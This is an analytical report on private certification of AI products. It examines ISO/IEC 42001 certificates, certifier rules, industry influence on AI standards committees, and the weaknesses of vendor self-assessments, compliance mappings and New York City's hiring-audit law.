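# Private accreditation of AI products: does certification track safety, and how can capture be prevented?

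## What is private accreditation of AI products, and what would it mean for it to track safety?

In private accreditation of AI products, non-governmental bodies write requirements for AI systems, or for the organisations that build and use them, examine vendors against those requirements, and certify those that pass. Buyers, insurers and some laws then rely on the certificates. Private accreditation is a form of private regulation, which McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014) describes as private actors making, implementing and enforcing rules that serve traditional public goals. McAllister observes that such regulation tends to develop where public regulation has gaps.

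Anda Bologa wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis in 2026 that the European Union had postponed some of its most demanding obligations for high-risk AI to 2027 and 2028, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Bologa calls it AI's first global trust mark, but notes that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude. So a company can earn the certificate honestly and still sell an unsafe product. How often that happens probably depends a good deal on who writes the requirements, who checks that they are met and who pays for the checking.

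The word "accreditation" has two meanings. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as the formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards. In hospital care, accreditation means approval of the hospital itself, so a hospital accreditor such as the Joint Commission does what ISO would call certification. "Private accreditation" as a general phrase follows the looser hospital sense. In this report, a *certifier* is a body in any industry that examines a vendor or product and grants or refuses a certificate, and an *accreditation body* is one that approves and supervises certifiers.

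### One certificate, from the standard to the buyer

On 21 October 2025, the certifier A-LIGN decided that the management system of Automation Anywhere, a Californian seller of business automation software, met ISO/IEC 42001. The resulting short *Certificate of Registration* (2025) depends on work by several parties.

The standard setters come first. They are ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published the standard in December 2023 after their joint committee on AI prepared it. They only write requirements. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, and ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* adds that it does not accredit certifiers either. A company that describes itself as "certified by ISO" is therefore misdescribing its certificate.

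The ISO standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) sets out a sequence of tasks for the vendor. The vendor defines the scope of its AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes it uses to govern AI. It writes criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses how risks could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, chooses controls to address them, and checks its choice against a reference list in an annex to make sure it has omitted no necessary controls. It then produces a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers approve the remaining risks.

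These tasks have some substance, since a vendor must consider harm to outsiders and explain in writing why it skipped a control. But the vendor draws the boundary and sets the threshold of acceptable risk. ISO (2023) summarises the standard as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Danny Manimbo, who runs the ISO and AI practice at the certifier Schellman, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs" and mandates no specific technical approach.

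A certificate's *scope statement* identifies what the certifier examined. Automation Anywhere's scope statement covers all the AI-based automation software the company delivers to customers, including its own models and the third-party language models it reaches through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. LRQA (2026), a British certifier, approved ANS Group only as a user of third-party AI tools such as Copilot. Both companies are certified under the same standard, so a buyer who read only the standard's name would miss the difference.

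The audit has two stages, a document review and then a full assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the documents reviewed in Stage 1 are the scope, the required policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. Some vendors pay for a readiness review to find and fix gaps privately before the audit. The process can be quick. IBM reported that Schellman certified the management of its Granite models in under three months and found no non-conformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard.

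A-LIGN's certificate runs for three years, to October 2028, and A-LIGN monitors the company during that time. AWS, for example, announced a certificate covering four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, as Patil reported in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Three years is a long time for an AI product. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that constantly changing products are difficult to certify and that a more detailed certification generally has a shorter useful life. A management-system certificate avoids this difficulty and can remain valid after every model in its scope has been retired, but only because it does not attest to how any of them behaves.

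Certifiers can seek accreditation from an accreditation body, which assesses them and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, repeats the assessment every year. ISO recommends that certifiers follow its rules but does not require them to be accredited. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* names Schellman as the certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), the American accreditation body, as the body that accredited Schellman. Schellman, accredited by ANAB, also issued the certificate that Anthropic (2025) announced. Buyers can check whether a certificate comes from an accredited certifier in CertSearch, a public database that leaves out unaccredited certificates.

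The last party is the *relying party*, meaning a buyer, insurer, regulator or court that acts on the certificate without repeating the examination. A-LIGN's certificate carries a notice that it "shall in no way imply" certification of the company's products, processes or services, whether inside or outside the scope. On a certificate for ANS Group, LRQA (2025) disclaims liability to anyone who relies on the document without a signed contract with LRQA, which a buyer would normally not have.

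Vendors are less careful. In *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system* (Elmer, 2025), Russ Elmer, general counsel of the software company ServiceNow, told customers that certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". A footnote limits the certification's scope to the management system. The footnote is accurate, but a hurried procurement officer will remember the sentence about capabilities, which makes a claim about the product that nobody examined for the certificate.

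### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs the certification of management systems of every kind, from quality to information security. A-LIGN cites it on the certificate. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) presents as an AI-specific supplement. AWS and Anthropic already had their certificates by then, so the first certifiers in this market worked for about a year without AI-specific rules of their own.

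The final draft of the supplement, which ISO dated January 2025, bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. The certifier also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses with generic content and point out opportunities for improvement that become evident during an audit.

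The draft requires the certifier to define what its audit team must know about the client's technical area. This includes both the field of AI, such as computer vision or language processing, and the application, such as fraud detection or healthcare. Team members can cover these areas between them, since one person may not have all the knowledge required. Certifiers must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note, this covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability for a defective model.

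The published version, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), also has a certificate template and a binding annex on audit time, with worked examples. These sensible rules address the conflict that arises when a certifier grades its own advice, but they do little about the conflict created by *issuer-pays*, in which the company being certified chooses and pays its certifier. ISO takes this arrangement for granted when it advises companies to evaluate several certification bodies before picking one. The rules cover the inputs to an audit, which are who the auditors are, what they know and how long they spend. The headings of ISO/IEC 42006 include nothing like a *back-check*, an independent re-examination of a sample of certified cases, which would measure how often a certifier gets the answer wrong.

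### Who judges, and what they judge

Assessments are classed by who conducts them. In a first-party assessment, the vendor examines itself. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone acting for the customer examines the vendor. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is a body separate from both. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an internal audit remains internal even if an outside firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf, so hiring an outsider does not turn a self-assessment into third-party evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 classes the certification of AI management systems as a third-party activity even though the vendor pays for it. A third-party certifier is therefore separate from the vendor, but it may still depend too heavily on the vendor's fees to risk displeasing it.

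Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate attests that a specific product, usually a specific version, meets the requirements for that product. An organisation certificate attests that a whole organisation is fit to do something, which is roughly what hospital accreditation does. A management-system certificate more narrowly attests that an organisation has and follows certain kinds of policies and processes for one subject. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by an international group of experts, uses "certification" for all of these and for the certification of personnel. Because this broad usage is normal, the claim "we are certified" conveys little unless it specifies what was certified.

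ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover an organisation's management system, and certifiers print this limit on the document. The *Certificate* of Auditdata, a Danish company, states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Newer schemes certify other things. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to certifying the product, while the Joint Commission's AI certification covers health care organisations. ISO/IEC 42006 also lets a product scheme use an existing management-system certificate to avoid double testing. This saves money, but it means that a product certificate may be based partly on an examination in which nobody tested the product.

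### Capture and its three points of entry

*Capture* occurs when a standard, an examination or its supervision shifts to serve the interests of those being judged. It does not require bribery or even bad faith. A committee where vendors have most of the expertise can write a lenient standard that every member sincerely believes is practical.

McAllister divides private regulation into standard setting, implementation and enforcement, and capture can occur at about the same stages of a certification scheme. During standard setting, vendors may help write requirements that they already meet or that leave the hard decisions to them. The Schwartz Reisman group did not allege capture, but it found a similar problem in draft AI governance standards, which gave clear procedures for making decisions but no clear direction on what to solve for: "is it safety? Trustworthiness? Efficiency? Profit?"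 The group expected that, without input from governments, standards would either overreach by setting societal goals or leave too much to individual implementers.

A vendor can influence the examination more directly, since it chooses the certifier, pays the fee, sets the scope and writes the statement of applicability from which the auditors start. Certifiers have some of the same influence over the bodies that supervise them. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page refers certifiers to a fee schedule, so certifiers pay the body that approves them. They can also choose among approvers. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) announced British and Dutch accreditation for the certifier BSI, and by March 2026 BSI had added ANAB, giving it three accreditations for the same standard (BSI, 2026). Having three supervisors could increase scrutiny, or it could weaken it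 because each supervisor knows the client can go elsewhere. Only the supervisors' records of suspensions and refusals would show which is happening.

Capture can affect the standard, the examination or the supervision of certifiers, and the symptoms and remedies differ in each case. If vendors have shaped the standard in their favor, an honest and competent auditor will certify an unsafe product because it meets the standard, and better auditors will not help. If vendors have corrupted the examination, the certified product does not meet the scheme's own standard, and a second auditor could discover this. If supervision has failed, bad certifiers stay in business even after others have discovered their poor work.

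A *false pass* is a certificate granted to a product or organisation that does not meet the safety level the certificate implies. It can be evidence of capture, but it can also result from an auditor's ignorance or haste, or from a change to the product after the audit. The direction of an auditor's errors is a clue to their cause, because incompetence should produce wrongful refusals as well as false passes, whereas pressure from paying clients pushes errors toward false passes.

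### Three senses of "tracks safety"

The claim that certification tracks safety can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

*Selection* means that certified products are safer than uncertified ones. Researchers can test this by comparing harm or defect rates in the two groups. Buyers care most about this difference, whatever its cause. *Improvement* means that certification makes products safer than they would otherwise have been. Testing this requires a comparison over time, or with similar vendors that did not seek the certificate, as in some studies of older ISO standards. *Detection* means that examiners find the defects that exist. Researchers can test this by independently re-examining the same products, or by planting known defects and counting how many the certifier reports.

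Detection, selection and improvement do not always occur together. Suppose that 20 of 100 products on a market are unsafe, that the vendors of 50 products apply for a certificate, and that careful vendors apply more often, so only 5 of the 50 are unsafe. If the certifier passes every applicant without examining the products, 10% of certified products are unsafe, against 30% of the rest. The certificate passes the selection test even though the certifier has detected nothing. That result would last only until the other vendors realised how easy it was to pass. Improvement can also occur without detection, if vendors prepare for an audit by fixing problems that it would have missed.

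A second example shows how much detecting unsafe products matters when every product is submitted for certification. Again, 20 of 100 products are unsafe. Certifier A passes 90% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones. Certifier B passes 95% of the safe products and 90% of the unsafe ones.

| | Certifier A | Certifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products passed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Unsafe products passed (of 20) | 4 | 18 |
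| All passes | 76 | 94 |
| Unsafe share of passes | 5.3% | 19.1% |
| Unsafe share of refusals | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 2 of 6 (33.3%) |

A buyer who picked a product at random would have a 20% chance of getting an unsafe one. Choosing a product certified by A cuts that chance to 5.3%, while choosing one certified by B barely lowers it, to 19.1%. B still passes a crude version of the selection test, because a third of the products it refuses are unsafe, compared with 19.1% of those it certifies. The finding that "certified products are safer" would therefore be true of both certifiers. Buyers need to know how much safer certified products are than the market as a whole.

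The odds that a certified product is unsafe equal the odds before certification times a multiplier, which is the certifier's pass rate for unsafe products divided by its pass rate for safe ones. In the example, the starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The multiplier is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, for A and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for B. A multiplier of 1 means that the certificate carries no information about safety, even if the audit took a long time.

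Outsiders can't see either pass rate, and the figures they can see can mislead. B's overall pass rate of 94% looks lax, but if only 4 products in 100 were unsafe, a good certifier that passed 97% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones would also pass about 94%. The record of harm among certified products can mislead too. If only 2 products in 100 were unsafe, B could advertise that 98% of the products it certified were safe, even though it passed nine in ten of the unsafe ones. An independent team could quickly tell the two certifiers apart by re-examining products they had passed. In the original example, a team that checked 50 of each certifier's passes should expect to find two or three unsafe products among A's and nine or ten among B's.

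This arithmetic assumes that somebody can identify the 20 unsafe products. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be used to identify them, because each vendor writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Even if an auditor catches every departure from the standard, certified products may still fail in ways their users would call unsafe. Testing whether certification tracks safety in any of the three senses therefore requires a measure from outside the scheme, such as injuries, security breaches or independent test results.

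## Who writes the standards for AI, and how much does industry control them?

The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 chose to let each vendor set its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the European Union, reports that a Microsoft employee edited the text. This doesn't by itself show capture, because AI standards have to be written by people who understand AI, and many of them work for companies that sell it. Showing capture would require evidence that their involvement made the standard easier for an unsafe product to pass.

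### How a draft becomes a standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification audits. A company takes part by joining a national body, which can then send the company's employees as experts. The experts draft the standards in working groups, and the national bodies vote on them. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

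The European Union's AI Act relies on a parallel committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It also works through national bodies, but the European Commission requests the standards and reviews them after the national bodies have held a public enquiry and a formal vote. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements.

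National standards bodies charge membership fees, and the experts who take part typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries support the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, funding to take part but no vote. In its 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission put the average annual grant at €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

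Work on standards for the AI Act is slow. The Commission first requested them in May 2023. JTC 21 sent a draft of EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, to public enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, and it took legal effect on 14 October. It was the first AI Act standard to get that far. The public enquiry on the logging standard was due in February 2025 but began in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The German enquiry on the risk management draft closed only on 11 November 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists that draft at €173.40 and up.

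A private consortium can skip most of these steps. It sets its own rules on who may join, who votes and what members pay, and no national body has to approve its standards. Some consortia have few members, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of leading AI developers, while others admit almost anyone.

### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whose colleagues described them as members. Including a few from conference biographies and similar pages, it found 143 people. It also counted the national AI committees that publish their membership.

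| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies (55% together) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
| France (AFNOR) | – | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (BSI) | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | – | – |

The JTC 21 sample is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000, including contributors in the national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, but saw no reason to expect bias in who declares it. Some bias seems likely, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

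A second count, based on a questionnaire that an ETUC-led JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025, gave the opposite result. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply includes neither a response rate nor a breakdown.

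The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Company employees make up 38% of the LinkedIn sample, and industry reaches 55% only when consultants are included. Both results could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. The identity of the consultants' clients would then matter a great deal, but consultants do not have to disclose it.

Neither count shows that the largest technology companies dominate by numbers. About 11 people in the LinkedIn sample, or 8%, currently work for Microsoft, IBM, Amazon or Google, and more than half of the company representatives are European. The claim of dominance rests on interviews about how active participants are. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. At least three national delegations regularly had a Microsoft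 employee as their head. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home but has some influence over it.

The national committees are the best evidence of industry's influence, because their membership lists are public and their countries cast the votes. Some evidence points against industry control. Small Business Standards, one of the four funded organisations, convenes the JTC 21 working group that drafts the risk management and quality management standards, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

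Much less is known about SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Participants in both committees said SC 42 was made up almost entirely of big technology companies. The latest ISO membership figures the observatory could find came from a 2004 study, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of SC 42's members work for AI vendors.

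Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the substance of the standards is meaningfully reviewed before approval. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission had resisted applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, arguing that those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

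### A clause that a product can fail

Membership counts can show an opportunity for capture. Evidence that industry used it has to come from the text. Suppose that a committee is writing a standard for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and has two clauses to choose from:

- *Threshold clause:* "The system shall flag at least 475 of 500 confirmed bleeds in scans selected by the examiner."
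- *Documentation clause:* "The provider shall define, document and periodically review criteria for acceptable detection performance."

Software that finds 350 of the 500 bleeds (70%) fails the threshold clause, but it can pass the documentation clause if its vendor decides that finding 65% is acceptable, records the reasons and reviews them each year. Software that finds 490 can fail the documentation clause if its vendor has lost the record of last year's review.

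The threshold clause also needs a limit on false alarms, since software that flagged every scan would otherwise pass. Vendors may still tune their products to the test, and a captured committee could set the threshold at 300. But outsiders can read that number and object to it, whereas they will probably never see the vendor's file.

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management resembles the documentation clause. According to BSI's summary of its scope, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not define an acceptable level. Legislators left that decision to the standard setters, whose draft so far lets each provider choose the level.

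There are innocent explanations for this. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that European standards usually avoid hard normative questions and that scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates for AI's many uses. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a good robustness standard should set clear requirements but let providers choose the tests, metrics and thresholds that suit their product. These are good reasons not to set one threshold for every AI system, but they don't justify letting a vendor keep its threshold private or check its own results. A committee that cannot agree on a threshold could still require each vendor to publish one and meet it on data that someone else selects.

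Undefined or badly defined terms can have a similar effect. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The same expert said that industry lobbying often kept ISO and IEC texts at the level of recommendations, which use "should", because requirements are expensive. Auditors can enforce only requirements, which use "shall". This is one anonymous account, though a first-hand one.

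The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest test of how much industry controls the standards. According to that expert, large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. JTC 21's experts objected that it did not fit the Act, the Commission ruled it unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to write EN 18286 instead. The dispute set the work back by more than a year. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so industry lost on the definition of risk. But EN 18286 is still a management-system standard, and its introduction treats quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, not as a level of performance. Industry is not solely responsible for that, because the Act itself requires providers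 to have a quality management system.

### The Coalition for Health AI

In American health care, the argument has centred on the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to build agreement on responsible uses of AI. Any organisation can join. By June 2025 it had 3,000 members, including hospitals, technology companies, start-ups and patient advocates, according to The Joint Commission (2025), which announced a partnership with CHAI that month.

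CHAI's most disputed proposal was a national network of assurance laboratories that would test health AI products. The candidates to run them included large health systems that develop AI themselves. In 2024 several House Republicans objected that established companies could gain power over smaller competitors, and warned of regulatory capture. In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health and human services, said that CHAI did not speak for the department. CHAI replied that it was not a regulator and pointed to its broad membership.

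The critics worry that a laboratory run by a client's competitor has a reason to refuse safe products, which could keep a better product off the market. This differs from the usual worry about certifiers that depend on their clients' fees.

A long membership list does not show who controls the standards, because 3,000 organisations cannot draft a document together. *Enhancing Trust in AI Through Industry Self-Governance* (Kaushik, 2022) summarises a paper by Joachim Roski and colleagues that favours self-governance in health AI. The paper's conditions are better tests, and include a governing board that represents every critical group, independent verification that certified organisations meet the standards, and an evaluation of whether the programme works. By 2026, CHAI's influence comes largely through the Joint Commission, whose AI certification for health care organisations builds on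 CHAI's work. CHAI does not need the health department's approval to have influence this way.

### The case for private standards

The fullest defence of private standard-setting is Mueller and Yoo's law review article *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). They argue that critics compare real committees with an imaginary regulator that is expert, fast and democratic all at once, when they should compare them with actual regulators. They point out that governments have chosen bad technical standards too, such as the Clipper Chip, an American government encryption scheme of the 1990s that saw little use and had serious security flaws. Without claiming that private standards are ideal, they argue that these do better than regulation on expertise, speed and global reach, and that good institutional design can manage the danger of capture.

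The claim about expertise is the strongest. Vendors know which tests are reproducible, which failures occur in use and which requirements nobody can meet. Mueller and Yoo concede that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. Committees can separate the knowledge from the interest by asking how a proposed change would affect the two pass rates from the previous section. If a vendor shows that the brain-scan test wrongly fails safe software because the examiner's images are corrupted, fixing the images lets more safe products pass and no more unsafe ones. If the vendor persuades the committee to replace the test with a documented review, more unsafe products pass. The same engineer could sincerely make both proposals, so committees should judge proposals by their likely effect on unsafe products, not by the proposer's employer or apparent motives.

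Europe has been slow to produce AI standards. EN 18286 took almost three years and five months from the Commission's request to legal effect, while the AI Act took about three years and three months from proposal to entry into force. The delay to the standards was a key reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Europe's record is an imperfect test of private standards, because JTC 21 had to satisfy a law that was still changing. Committees seem to work fastest on topics that place the least burden on vendors. SC 42 was quicker than JTC 21 and has produced dozens of documents since 2017, but Mueller and Yoo note that most of them cover management, governance and basic terminology.

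A company can show the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers in Texas and Tokyo, which no national regulator can offer. But a definition that favors vendors also applies wherever the standard is used. The EU noticed the problem with the standard's definition of "risk" only because it had a law to compare it against.

Mueller and Yoo also expect competition to weed out bad standards. They point to Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. Wi-Fi users could tell that it was faster. But vendors choose safety standards, and the patients or job applicants who bear the harm often don't know which standard applied. Vendors then have reason to pick the cheapest standard that their buyers will accept. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that this kind of race to the bottom is possible, but their Wi-Fi example gives little reason to think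 competition would prevent it.

The claim that institutions can manage capture has some support from the ISO/IEC 42001 dispute. In that case, though, the Commission had the power to refuse the text and the staff to review it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. They found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. This looks more like private drafting under public supervision than an alternative to regulation. A vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001 in the United States uses a standard that did not go through such a review.

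## What goes wrong when vendors assess themselves and write their own compliance mappings?

In the cheapest assessment schemes, the vendor judges whether its own product meets the standard. This self-assessment is often based on a *compliance mapping*, or crosswalk, a table that matches the vendor's existing controls to the clauses of a standard or law. Outside auditors may start from the same table, so its mistakes can end up in certificates too.

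The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes cloud security guidance, runs a public registry for such self-assessments. Its AI Controls Matrix reached 247 control objectives in 18 domains in June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). At the programme's lowest level, STAR for AI Level 1, a vendor answers a questionnaire about those controls and publishes the answers. OneShield, which sells insurance software, listed its AI Hub in the registry in November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) describes the questionnaire as yes/no questions that a customer or auditor might want to ask.

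Vendors can also run their answers through Valid-AI-ted, an automated checker that scores them, suggests improvements and adds a badge to the listing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. SecurityBrief UK reported that vendors using the older cloud questionnaire received their scores privately and could revise and resubmit, up to ten times if they were not members. The checker grades written answers, so it can catch a vague answer but not a well-written false one. Private resubmissions also let vendors practise writing answers that score well.

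### How a vendor builds a mapping

Take the brain-scan software described earlier, which looks for bleeding. Suppose its vendor wants to show a hospital that it meets this clause: "After release, the provider shall monitor how many bleeds the system misses, and correct the system if misses exceed the provider's limit."

The vendor first chooses the scope, meaning the products, versions and customers that the table will cover. It then lists the controls it already has, such as policies, tests and logs, and matches each one to a clause. Next it attaches evidence that the control exists. Finally it marks the gaps, which are clauses that no control fully meets. The finished row might look like this:

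| Column | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Hosted version of the software |
| Clause | Monitor missed bleeds; correct the system if misses exceed the limit |
| Control | Monitoring Policy, section 4: "The product team reviews performance every quarter" |
| Evidence | Monitoring Policy, approved March 2025 |
| Status | Met |
| Gap | None |

A vendor can have the policy and quote it accurately even though nobody counts missed bleeds. This can happen in at least four ways.

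- **Narrow scope.** The row covers only the version that runs on the vendor's servers. If 70 of its 100 hospitals run the software on their own machines and send nothing back, nobody is monitoring most of the patients.
- **A weaker control called equivalent.** "Performance" in the policy may mean uptime and processing speed. The product team can review both every quarter without learning that the software misses bleeds.
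- **A document in place of a test.** The evidence is the policy itself, which shows only that somebody planned the reviews. Evidence of a review would be its results: how many scans the team checked, how many bleeds doctors confirmed and how many of those the software missed.
- **An outdated model version.** The team may have done one careful review of version 2 before the vendor replaced it with version 3. The row has no column for the version, so "Met" stays in place.

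A hospital could expose most of these problems by asking the vendor to add columns for the software version, the share of installations covered, and the latest measured result with its date. The vendor has little reason to add them unprompted, because admitting a gap creates work and might lose the sale, and a doubtful "Met" causes no trouble unless someone checks it.

### Chained mappings

Standards bodies and consultants also publish mappings between frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released a mapping from its AI matrix to ISO/IEC 42001. *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)*, by Precize, which contributed to the matrix, lists a mapping from the matrix to NIST AI 600-1. NIST AI 600-1 is the generative-AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework sets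 no performance thresholds, so even a perfect match to it can't show that a product performs well enough.

These tables save work because a vendor can reuse one set of answers for several customers. But many of the matches are partial, so a vendor can wrongly conclude that its policy covers everything in a law because the policy matches the matrix and the matrix matches the law.

Suppose a law requires the brain-scan vendor to count missed bleeds, count them separately for children, and correct the software when there are too many. A standard requires the count and the correction but does not mention children. The vendor's policy requires only the count. One consultant marks the policy as covering the standard, and another marks the standard as covering the law. Each has excused one missing requirement. Anyone who combines their two tables would conclude that the vendor meets the law, even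 though it has neither a separate count for children nor any duty to fix the software.

The losses can add up quickly. For example, a law, a standard and a control framework might each have ten requirements, with any match being one to one. If the standard meets eight of the law's requirements and the framework meets eight of the standard's, the framework meets between six and eight of the law's, depending on whether its gaps fall on the parts of the standard that match the law. A vendor that meets eight of the framework's requirements may then meet as few as four of the law's. Tables that record each match with a tick don't show these losses.

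What a compliance mapping loses is harder to notice when the two frameworks share vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act both call for risk assessment, but of different risks. A vendor that relies on its work under the standard to show compliance with the Act could present an estimate of its own legal exposure as an assessment of danger to patients. It is safer to use a published crosswalk to find the relevant clauses, and then compare the vendor's controls directly with the final text.

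### What vendors leave out

AI developers often publish *model cards*, short documents about a model's intended use, test results and limitations. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, adapted the idea for public purchasing. Its version, the FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors to answer. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets for how much they disclosed and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them.

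Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score for this. But 22 earned the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

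Vendors may have left answers blank for reasons other than dishonesty. The coalition posts FactSheets in a searchable public registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising and worried about what competitors might learn. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. Neither the study nor the coalition's own review shows how many of the completed answers were wrong. The study measured the amount of information, not its accuracy, and the review mainly checked whether vendors had filled in the form.

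### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary online. But each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can reach opposite answers, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

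The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The searches and a follow-up survey turned up audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

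The researchers could not call the other 373 employers non-compliant. An employer without a public audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be withholding a bad result. They named this *null compliance*. A regulator cannot calculate even a basic compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, and the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day. But a published audit that reveals bias could help a plaintiff in a far more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

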